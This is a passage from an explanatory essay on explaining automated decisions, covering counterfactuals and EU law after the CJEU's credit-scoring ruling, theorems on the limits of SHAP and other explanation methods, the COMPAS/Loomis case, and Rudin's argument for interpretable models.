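Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data and y′ is the output she wanted. The first term penalises altered data that do not produce that output. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from her real data. The search raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the output is close enough to y′.

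Suppose a company uses this invented score, with a pass mark of 12:

score = monthly income / 100 − debt / 500

An applicant with an income of €1,800 and debts of €4,000 scores 18 − 8 = 10, so the company refuses her. She would have scored 12 and passed if her income had been €2,000 (20 − 8) or her debts had been €3,000 (18 − 6). The company can truthfully tell her that she needed €200 more income or €1,000 less debt. It could also tell her that an income of €1,900 with debts of €3,500 would have been enough.

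Which change counts as smallest depends on how it is measured. In euros, the €200 change in income is smaller than the €1,000 change in debt. But Wachter and colleagues advise dividing each change by how much that item typically varies between people, because €200 is a larger step in income than in debt. If incomes typically vary by €400 and debts by €2,500, the change in income measures 200/400 = 0.5 and the change in debt 1,000/2,500 = 0.4, so the change in debt is smaller. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, but the CJEU did not say how many a company must give, or who chooses them. CK's dispute began with a company that had apparently given her the wrong explanation, and a company in that position could now pick the most convenient of several true ones.

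*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines what must be true for counterfactual explanations to be useful. It applies the same criticism to American refusal notices, since both kinds of explanation highlight a few facts and leave out the rest.

One assumption is that a person can change one part of her data without changing the rest. The applicant might take a job that pays €200 more but need a car to get there, and borrow €1,000 to buy it. Her score would then be 20 − 10 = 10, the same as before. The typical variation between people is also a poor guide to how much effort a change takes. Repaying €1,000 may be easy for someone with savings and impossible for someone without them, and only the applicant knows whether she has savings.

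Barocas and colleagues also point out that changing a fact to satisfy the model can affect other parts of a person's life. An applicant who empties her savings to repay a debt may qualify for the phone but be unable to pay for a repair. The advice is also reliable only while the model stays the same. If the company raises the pass mark to 13 while she is paying off her debt, she will return with the 12 points she was told to get and fail again. Some models are not monotonic, so an applicant who goes beyond the recommended change may lose what she gained.

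With data like CK's, some counterfactuals would be useless as advice. She can't act on being told that an older person would have got the contract, though she might still want to know, because she would learn that her age had counted against her. Whether a counterfactual lets a person contest a decision is a separate question, as the case of teachers in Houston suggests.

### Trade secrets and the fear of gaming

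D&B relied on secrecy as its defence throughout the case. According to Richard de la Tour, a profiling algorithm is a trade secret under the case law of Austria's Supreme Court, and an Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger such a secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because EU law requires access and secrecy to be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets may limit access but do not entitle a company to refuse all information.

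A company that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it, part of it or perhaps none. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the expert's comparison cases, so an official could check D&B's explanation against a hundred other scores without showing them to CK. As the Vienna court had recognised, a person who cannot see the evidence may be unable to judge the explanation or argue against it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that consumers still cannot get the weights directly from a credit agency, but calls the duty to disclose them to an authority a first step.

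Counterfactuals only partly avoid the conflict. The company doesn't disclose its formula, but applicants may be able to work it out from the statements. The applicant above, given both statements, knows that an income of €2,000 with debts of €4,000 would just pass, and so would €1,800 with debts of €3,000. If she guesses that the rule is a straight line, she can calculate that the required income is €1,200 plus a fifth of the debt, and then predict the company's decision about anybody. Two statements would reveal far less about a model with hundreds of inputs, but many applicants could pool what they had been told. Barocas and colleagues describe this as a tension between making the explanations useful and keeping the model hidden.

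Companies also fear that people will game a system once they understand it, by changing an input without changing what it was supposed to measure. The applicant could borrow €1,000 from her brother, pay off part of her recorded debt and score 12, although she owed as much as before. An applicant who followed the same advice by really repaying €1,000 would get the same score and be better able to pay. The worry carries more weight for data that people can easily alter. It would be a poor reason to conceal how a score treats someone's date of birth, which they cannot change. The CJEU did not discuss gaming, so a company that fears it would probably have to raise it as part of its claim to secrecy.

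### After the ruling

The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so the case went back to the court in Vienna, which had to decide exactly what D&B must give CK. Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) had suspended at least one other data protection complaint until the CJEU ruled.

Within two weeks, on 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association and asked it to inform its members. It told them to expect a high standard. A general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the information had to concern the individual's case. That goes beyond the aggregate weights that the Amsterdam court had accepted. The authority mentioned counterfactuals as one possibility. It regarded the Austrian rule on trade secrets as contrary to EU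 law and told companies that they might have to submit their secrets to it for the balancing. It warned that it could fine companies that failed to answer properly, and offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring.

The European Commission has since proposed rewording Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The change would make fully automated decisions easier to justify, but it would take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopted it. The Commission did not propose rewording Article 15(1)(h), which gives CK the right to an explanation.

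### Two newer rights

People in the European Union may also have a right to an explanation under two newer laws. Article 86 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring systems. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers assessments of whether a consumer can repay a loan.

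| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which another business draws strongly | A decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
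| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for processing the data, such as D&B | The deployer | The lender |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |

Neither of the newer laws requires the decision to be solely automated. If a bank employee read a score and then decided for herself, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, but the bank could still owe an explanation under the directive. Górski considers the directive much clearer on this point. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, so it is too early to know how lenders will comply. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes services that a customer pays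 for in instalments as she receives them.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive covers that. It matters more for decisions about jobs, education and public benefits, where no equivalent directive exists and a member of staff often makes the final decision. CDBF expects that CK's case could guide courts when they interpret Article 86.

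It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law adopted that year postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so read alone it has applied since August 2026. But it gives rights only against deployers of high-risk systems, and the article that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, and exempts some of them, was postponed. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A refused job applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right. Both readings are reasonable, and a court will have to choose between them.

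### Scoring explanation methods against Article 86

A duty to give "clear and meaningful explanations" doesn't specify which tool engineers should use. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to translate the duty into technical properties. They rated ten widely used explanation methods from 1 to 5 on each property and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1 for each legal provision.

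On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 should name all the inputs that influenced the result and no others. It should also stay much the same for similar cases, mention few inputs and, to some extent, resist manipulation. SHAP, the attribution method that divides a result among the inputs, ranked first with an average score of 0.80, based on 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity. The next two methods, which both explain results with rules, averaged 0.68 and 0.67.

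DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, got only 1 out of 5 for stability because it can return different answers each time it runs. In the example of the invented score, more than one answer is true, and the program may find any of them. A company could remove much of this variation by fixing in advance how to choose among the true answers. By the formula that Sovrano and colleagues use, DiCE's total is also 0.67, which ties it for third place. A stability rating of 3 would raise it to second.

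The ranking thus depends heavily on the ratings, which are judgements, not measurements. The researchers had ChatGPT draft them from the literature and then changed every one. The order of the methods stayed the same when the researchers varied the weight of each legal requirement, but this tests their reading of the law, not the ratings. SHAP's full marks for faithfulness apply to exact calculations, and even an exact calculation gives different reasons when the lender chooses a different baseline. Sovrano and colleagues say the scores are meant to help engineers choose promising methods and do not prove legal compliance.

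### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks this effort is misdirected from the start. He argues that developers built explanation tools to find faults in their own models, and that consumers get little from the numbers these tools produce. He cites studies, some his own, in which lawyers did not know how to interpret such output. A bank that passes it on to a customer formally complies with the law but leaves her no better able to defend her interests.

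Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that leads from them to the judgment, but nobody expects her to describe what went on in her brain as she reached it. If she relied on an expert witness, she cannot simply report that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules in an argument that the customer can challenge. The bank would then have to defend its rule, which American law does not require of lenders.

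Górski finds some support in the European guidelines on automated decisions, under which an organisation should say why it considers each category of data relevant. The CJEU relied on the same guidelines in CK's case, but it asked for the procedure "actually applied", which a good justification need not describe. A judge's written reasons may be sound even if a hunch decided the case, because a higher court can test the reasons. A credit score is different because the company applies the same calculation to everyone, and a persuasive letter about one customer might have nothing to do with that calculation. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, with added logical rules to keep them accurate. He acknowledges that such models sometimes present false information as fact. CK had already received a clear account of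 her credit standing that did not match the refusal, and a better-argued version would not have helped her.

A justification is most useful once the person knows what the company actually did. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A lender that admitted to scoring people by date of birth, address and sex would have to argue that these are financial or economic circumstances, and a customer could dispute that without knowing any statistics.

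## A proof about what the explanation of one decision can reveal

An explanation of one decision can be true and still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for models that work on tables of data, such as credit files. With a few exceptions, the recipient of an explanation can conclude nothing for certain about other decisions without also knowing that the model is simple in some respect. The proof assumes that the deployer is honest and calculates the explanation exactly, so better software would not remove this limit.

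### Ruling out models

Günther and colleagues represent what an applicant knows as a set of models that the bank might be using. At first the set contains every model of some general type, such as every decision tree. A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether income is below £32,000, and its depth is the largest number of questions any applicant can face. When the applicant learns her score, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation then lets her rule out models that fit her score but would have produced a different explanation.

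Almost any explanation rules out a few models, so the test has to be stricter. Imagine drawing a random group S of other applicants and listing every combination of scores that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if, for some groups that could plausibly turn up, it makes this list shorter:

Pr( F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S ) > 0

F_predict is the set of models that fit her score, and F_explain is the set of those that also fit the explanation. |S means the combinations of scores that a set of models can give to group S, and ⊊ means that the first set of combinations lacks at least one that is in the second. If an explanation fails this test, it rules out no results for other people that her score didn't already rule out.

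"We refused you because your score was too low" is faithful but uninformative, because it only repeats the decision. It is also insufficient under Regulation B. How much an explanation can reveal also depends on what the applicant already knows. If she has the bank's complete scorecard, her set of possible models contains only one, and no explanation can narrow it further.

### Same slope, opposite decisions

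A gradient explanation reports how steeply the score rises or falls as each input moves slightly away from the applicant's own value. Suppose a model has a single input x, on a scale that puts the applicant at 0, and approves anyone who scores above 0. The bank might be using either of these models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x − 100x³

Both f and g give her a score of 0, so she just misses approval, and both have a slope of 1 at her position. The explanation is therefore the same for both, that a higher x would help. If she raises x to 0.2, f gives her 0.2 and approves her, but g gives her 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and refuses her by a wider margin than before.

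Besides the slope at 0, she needs a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. If the curvature is at most β, a straight-line estimate at distance d is wrong by at most βd²/2. With β = 1 and d = 0.2, the error is at most 0.02, so her score would be between 0.18 and 0.22 and she could be sure of approval. This limit rules out g, whose curvature reaches 120 at 0.2. A limit on the slope would not be enough. If she knows that the slope is never steeper than 2 in either direction, her score at 0.2 must lie between −0.4 and 0.4, and learning that the slope at 0 is 1 leaves that range unchanged, since the score could change direction immediately afterwards.

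Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when the slope has a limit, but are informative when both the slope and the curvature have known limits. A bank with a more complicated model could make the gradient informative by stating a distance around the applicant's file within which the slope changes no faster than a given rate, provided that the slope also has a limit.

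### Counterfactuals, SHAP and anchors

An anchor consists of a rule that the applicant fits, such as "income below £32,000 and debts above £5,000", and the rule's precision, which is the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision as she did. The results for anchors, SHAP and counterfactuals follow the same pattern as those for gradients.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
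|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on slope | Slope and curvature both have known limits |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | No smaller change would have worked, or the tree has a known maximum depth |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
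| Anchor without exceptions | | Always, for trees |

A woman who learns that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan knows the result for only one altered file. A sufficiently complex model might still refuse her at £45,100, or at £45,000 with slightly different debts. If the bank could guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, she would also know that the model refuses every file closer to hers than the altered one. In practice, programs find counterfactuals using search shortcuts that cannot give this guarantee. Finding the smallest change in any single input is not enough either, because it doesn't rule out smaller changes to several inputs at once. If the model's slope has a known limit, the bank could make an ordinary counterfactual informative by also reporting the altered file's score, which shows how far that file is from the approval line.

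The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP takes into account the model's behaviour far from the applicant. In the common version that Günther and colleagues study, the calculation mixes her values with those of other people, so her SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for files that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can isolate each member of any other group, give them any scores, and adjust scores elsewhere to keep the average the same, without changing her SHAP values. The same problem arises in models that add up a separate score for each input, if those scores can be arbitrarily complex. SHAP then correctly shows how the score for her income of £30,000 compares with the average, but she cannot infer what £30,100 would have scored.

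Applicants would not solve the problem by pooling any finite number of explanations, because a complex enough model could fit all of them and still give the next group any results. Overlapping anchors can be an exception. Suppose that 1,000 people fit one rule and the bank refuses 900 of them, while a narrower rule covers 500 of the same people and the bank refuses 400 of those. The 100 people it did not refuse all fit the narrower rule, so it must have refused the other 500. Combining the two rules therefore gives a rule with no exceptions, which covers the people who fit the first rule but not the narrower one.

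### What the definition leaves out

People can still learn a lot from an explanation that is "uninformative" in this sense. An explanation counts as informative only if it rules out some combination of results, and making one very unlikely is not enough. If an anchor has a precision of 95 per cent, the chance that ten randomly chosen people who fit the rule all got the opposite decision is less than one in a trillion. The anchor is still uninformative, because for any ten people there is some deep tree that gives all of them the opposite decision and keeps the precision at 95 per cent. Similarly, an applicant who knows her own score can work out the average score from her SHAP values, because they add up to the difference between the two. Günther and colleagues leave the study of conclusions that hold with high probability to future research.

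An "informative" explanation may still be of little use. If the limit on curvature in the example were 1,000 instead of 1, the applicant could be sure of approval only up to x = 0.002. A tree with a known maximum depth of 20 can still divide applicants into more than a million groups. The theorem does not measure how much information an explanation gives, and Günther and colleagues describe being informative as necessary but far from sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

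### Whether a change would help

An applicant may want to know only whether a higher income would help or hurt her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP may be no better than guessing even at this. The theorem covers attribution methods whose numbers add up to the gap between a person's score and the baseline average, and which treat each input separately if the inputs do not interact. It also covers integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the person.

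The reason is easiest to see in a model whose only input is income. SHAP gives income the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average score. If she scores 10 and the average is 20, income gets −10. That number doesn't depend on whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, so two models in which it has opposite effects can produce the same −10.

Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a change helps will recognise half of the models in which it helps and half of those in which it hurts, so the two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total if the model could be any function made of straight pieces, as many neural networks can be, and the baseline includes records outside the range in question. Earlier theorems were narrower. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, Fokkema and colleagues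 had shown that such methods can fail for people near the approval line, and Han and colleagues had shown that the methods misdescribe a model in some neighbourhood. The newer theorem shows that they can fail at any applicant's own file.

The proof concerns the worst case, so the researchers also tested trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public data sets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They tested whether explanations could show which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the model was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. On the tables, gradients sometimes did much better, and so did LIME, which fits a simple straight-line model to the outputs for files similar to a person's. The researchers suspect this is because the networks trained on tables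 were often fairly simple, but they found no way to know in advance which method would work.

The paper suggests running the model on altered inputs instead. Suppose the slope is at most 1 and someone wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By the paper's formula, five random trials would detect such a change more than 90 per cent of the time for a single input, with no false alarms. Ten inputs varied together would need about 20,000 trials. That is probably easy for a bank, but not for an applicant who has to ask the bank to run each one.

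### Checking explanations from outside

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers whether outsiders without access to the model could catch false explanations by pooling people's data, decisions and explanations. Many explanations amount to a claim that the model follows some simple rule in a region around the applicant. To test the claim, outsiders need to see decisions about other people in that region. The number of cases they need is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region holds one applicant in a million, a million applications will contain, on average, one person from it.

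The regions can shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the decision alternates from one sphere to the next. For a person on the outer sphere, any straight-line explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. With 10 inputs that is about one person in 20,000, and with 30 inputs about one in 69 trillion. Real credit data are not arranged in spheres. The researchers think outsiders could check anchors on tables with few inputs, but they conclude that for complex models with many inputs, an auditor needs access to the model itself. Their theorems do not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region.

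The court's expert in Vienna thought that a list of at least 100 other people might be enough to check D&B's explanation. His test was feasible because the formula he wanted the company to disclose would apply to all of them, so any one of their scores could show that it was false. An explanation meant to hold only for files close to CK's could be tested only with people very much like her. The expert too wanted access to the system if doubts remained.

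### The person who asks only about her own case

These theorems are about how a model treats inputs it has not yet judged. Günther and colleagues justify this focus by pointing out that people use explanations to draw conclusions about other cases. Someone who plans to apply again does this, because her next application will differ from the first. Even if she reaches the recommended income, she will be older and her debts may have changed.

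A person contesting a past decision may not need to predict anything. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* discusses a rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if he had been white. This explanation describes the outcome for his file with only his race changed, so under the theorem it may reveal nothing about decisions on other people. It still gives him grounds to demand a review of his rejection, without having to show that the system disadvantages a whole group.

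He would have difficulty getting that statement, because the employer could truthfully say instead that another year of experience would have been enough. Checking one characteristic at a time may also miss the problem. A model might still reject a woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With three such characteristics and one alternative for each, there are seven combinations to check, and each additional characteristic roughly doubles that number. The paper proposes letting people test a limited number of altered files of their own choosing.

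*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* recommends similar access and identifies three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision. The first is a mistake in the data. If the bank has the wrong income on file, it can run the corrected file through the model once and see exactly what the decision would be, however complex the model is. The second is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the bank could have trained 100 models that differ only in reasonable or arbitrary choices, and 40 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever decision is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so she can object that her refusal depended on which one the bank happened to use. The third is evidence that was not part of the model's input, such as the drafts of a student accused of cheating.

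The same paper finds post-hoc explanations weaker for this purpose. If an applicant with an almost identical file gets the loan, and there is no good reason to treat the two applicants differently, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it might be the approval.

Feature attributions are also less useful than counterfactuals to someone who asks only about her own case. If the bank tells her that income contributed −12 to her score, she will probably want to know whether a higher income would have got her the loan. SHAP, a feature attribution method, may be no better than random guessing at answering that. A counterfactual directly gives the result for an application with changed details.

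### How complex real models are

The negative results apply when the recipient cannot rule out arbitrarily complex models. Every bank's model has limits, but an applicant usually doesn't know them, and they aren't always obvious from the model's components. Each tree in a gradient-boosted model may test only a few conditions, yet hundreds of trees added together can divide applicants very finely. If the number of trees has no limit, SHAP can be uninformative even when each tree tests a single condition, because together the trees can form the arbitrarily complex separate scores described above. With a fixed number of trees, SHAP may provide some information, but the theorem does not establish how much.

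SHAP may do better on real data than under the proof's assumptions. The proof requires that nobody in the random group has exactly the same value as the applicant. That is plausible for income to the penny, but not for the number of late payments or a yes/no entry, where thousands of people have the same value. The proof therefore does not carry over directly to most credit files, although SHAP may still be unreliable for them.

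The tests by Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that some trained models are simple enough for gradients to work, but someone would have to examine a particular model to find out whether it is one of them. The depth of a tree or a limit on curvature is a fact about the whole system, so an applicant cannot learn it from an explanation of her own decision. The bank would have to state that fact alongside the explanation, or use a model simple enough for her to see it.

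## The COMPAS risk score and models simple enough to read

A model simple enough to read helps people only if its owner lets them read it. American courts use a score called COMPAS to predict who will reoffend. Its formula may well be simple enough to read, but the developer keeps it secret. A Wisconsin man who was scored before his sentencing asked to see how the score was calculated, and the state's highest court refused.

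### A prison sentence and a secret score

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments supervise offenders and plan their treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

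Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and argued that he could not check his score without knowing how Northpointe weighed the factors behind it. His expert witness pointed out that the judge did not know either, and could not tell which state's population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute the scores with other evidence. The report also listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests, which he could check for mistakes. He could have corrected a wrong entry, but he could not have worked out whether the correction would change his score, or objected to the weight Northpointe gave that entry.

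Secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis complained that COMPAS counted his sex against him, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. Neither side knew the method, so they could not settle this. The court accepted the use of sex anyway, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate. In CK's case in Vienna, the European judges later required a company in Northpointe's position to show its secrets to a court or an authority.

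Instead of an explanation, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ordered limits and warnings. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge of five things:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
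- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

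Loomis had asked for an explanation of his own score, and the court responded with warnings about COMPAS in general. The warnings give judges good reasons to be wary of every COMPAS score, but judges can't tell from them whether Loomis's was wrong.

### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. COMPAS is one of her main examples. Based on its documentation, she thinks it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. If so, Loomis could not see how his score was calculated because the model was a trade secret, not because it was hard to explain.

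Many post-hoc methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong in some cases, since a perfect one could replace the original. If the two models agree 90 per cent of the time, the imitation is wrong about one person in ten, and people who receive an explanation can't tell whether they are among those cases.

A model that reproduces another model's outputs may still misrepresent how that model produced them. Race correlates with age and criminal record in American data, so a model that used race could predict COMPAS scores fairly well even if COMPAS ignored race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this in 2016, when it inferred from its own statistical model that the scores depended on race. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. That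 finding comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it does not depend on how COMPAS works.

Rudin's argument about imitations is weaker against counterfactuals, which can be checked against the model itself. But she also has practical objections to black boxes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, and a published formula would make the omission obvious.

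She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This goes further than the CFPB's withdrawn circulars, which required a lender to give up a model only if the lender could not give accurate reasons for its decisions. Her milder proposal is to make organisations that introduce black boxes report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

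### Three rules learned from Florida records

Rudin's group had already looked for an alternative to COMPAS. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

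share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ, the penalty for length, set at 0.005, each extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least half a per cent of the training records, or about 31 people. CORELS also proves that no other list made from the same conditions would have a smaller sum of error rate and length penalty.

One of its lists has three rules and a default. The user goes down the list and stops at the first line that fits:

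1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. For anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. For anyone with more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. For everyone else, predict no new charge.

The researchers repeatedly derived lists like this from nine tenths of the records and tested them on the rest. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is much smaller than the variation between tests.

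Neither result is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. The lists also had the advantage of being trained on records from the same county, while COMPAS uses a national sample. But more complex methods trained on the same records, including random forests (which combine many decision trees), did no better than the short lists.

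A hypothetical 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the prediction is a new charge. His age and record are the complete reason, and nobody had to choose a baseline or run a separate program to find it. If one of the offences belongs to someone else with his name, he can work out that no rule would fit without it and the prediction would change. He can also see that a woman of his age and record would get the same prediction, the kind of thing Loomis could not find out about COMPAS. A list this short is a shallow decision tree, so it is among the models that Günther and colleagues proved explainable.

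### Six methods and one defendant

If the court had used a black box instead, the reasons given to the defendant might have depended on the explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to predict from seven facts whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high-risk. They explained its predictions with six post-hoc methods, including SHAP, LIME and gradients. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were defendants for whom the facts that one method ranked higher tended to rank lower under the other. The researchers calculated the Shapley values exactly, so approximation error cannot explain SHAP's disagreements with the other methods. The methods disagreed even more on a set of German credit records with twenty inputs.

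Two explanation methods can rank the same inputs differently and both be correct. Suppose a risk score is 5 × prior offences − age, and the average defendant is 35 and has three prior offences. A gradient measures how much a small change in each input would move the score. It ranks prior offences first, because one more offence moves the score by 5 and one more year of age moves it by only 1. SHAP measures how much each input moves a defendant's score away from the average. For a 20-year-old with three prior offences, it gives 0 to the offences and 15 to age. If he received only one of these rankings, he could easily confuse what sets him apart from the average defendant with what would change his score the most.

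Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across such disagreements between explanation methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey, 14 people described how they dealt with these disagreements in their work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, five had no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. That would make the reasons more consistent, but methods that agree can still leave out what the defendant needs to know.

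### Explanations from an opponent

A developer looking for faults in a model can try several explanation methods and learn from each. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) contrast this with a bank that has refused someone a loan and would rather she did not challenge the refusal. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the records it compares her with. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that the bank should have chosen differently.

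Their experiments suggest that a deployer would have many explanations to choose from. With a common type of black-box model, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a set of German credit records. On medical data, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP could give different reasons for the same patient even when the predictions matched. Deployers can also deliberately manipulate explanations, but a bank may never need to do so if it can pick the most convenient of several defensible ones.

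An outside examiner has to be able to run the model to check whether its explanations fit. Bordt and colleagues say that an examiner who can do this should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approvals between groups. This is good advice for finding discrimination but, like any audit, it does not correct a mistake in one applicant's file. A regulator could help applicants by fixing the explanation method and comparison group in advance, but the bank would still choose the model and so keep some influence over the reasons. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to resist manipulation better, but knew of no study that had tested this between parties with opposed interests.

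### How much accuracy a simple model costs

Rudin rejects her critics' worry that simple models make more mistakes, calling the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for data in meaningful columns, such as age and income. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained more by using readable models to find and correct problems in the data.

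Recent evidence from tables of data mostly supports her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 442,067 responses to an American health survey. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random person who had had a heart attack above a random person who had not. The best model, a large model already trained on other tables, scored 0.8440. An explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs, scored 0.8430. These scores were measured after removing two inputs that could be results of heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst models.

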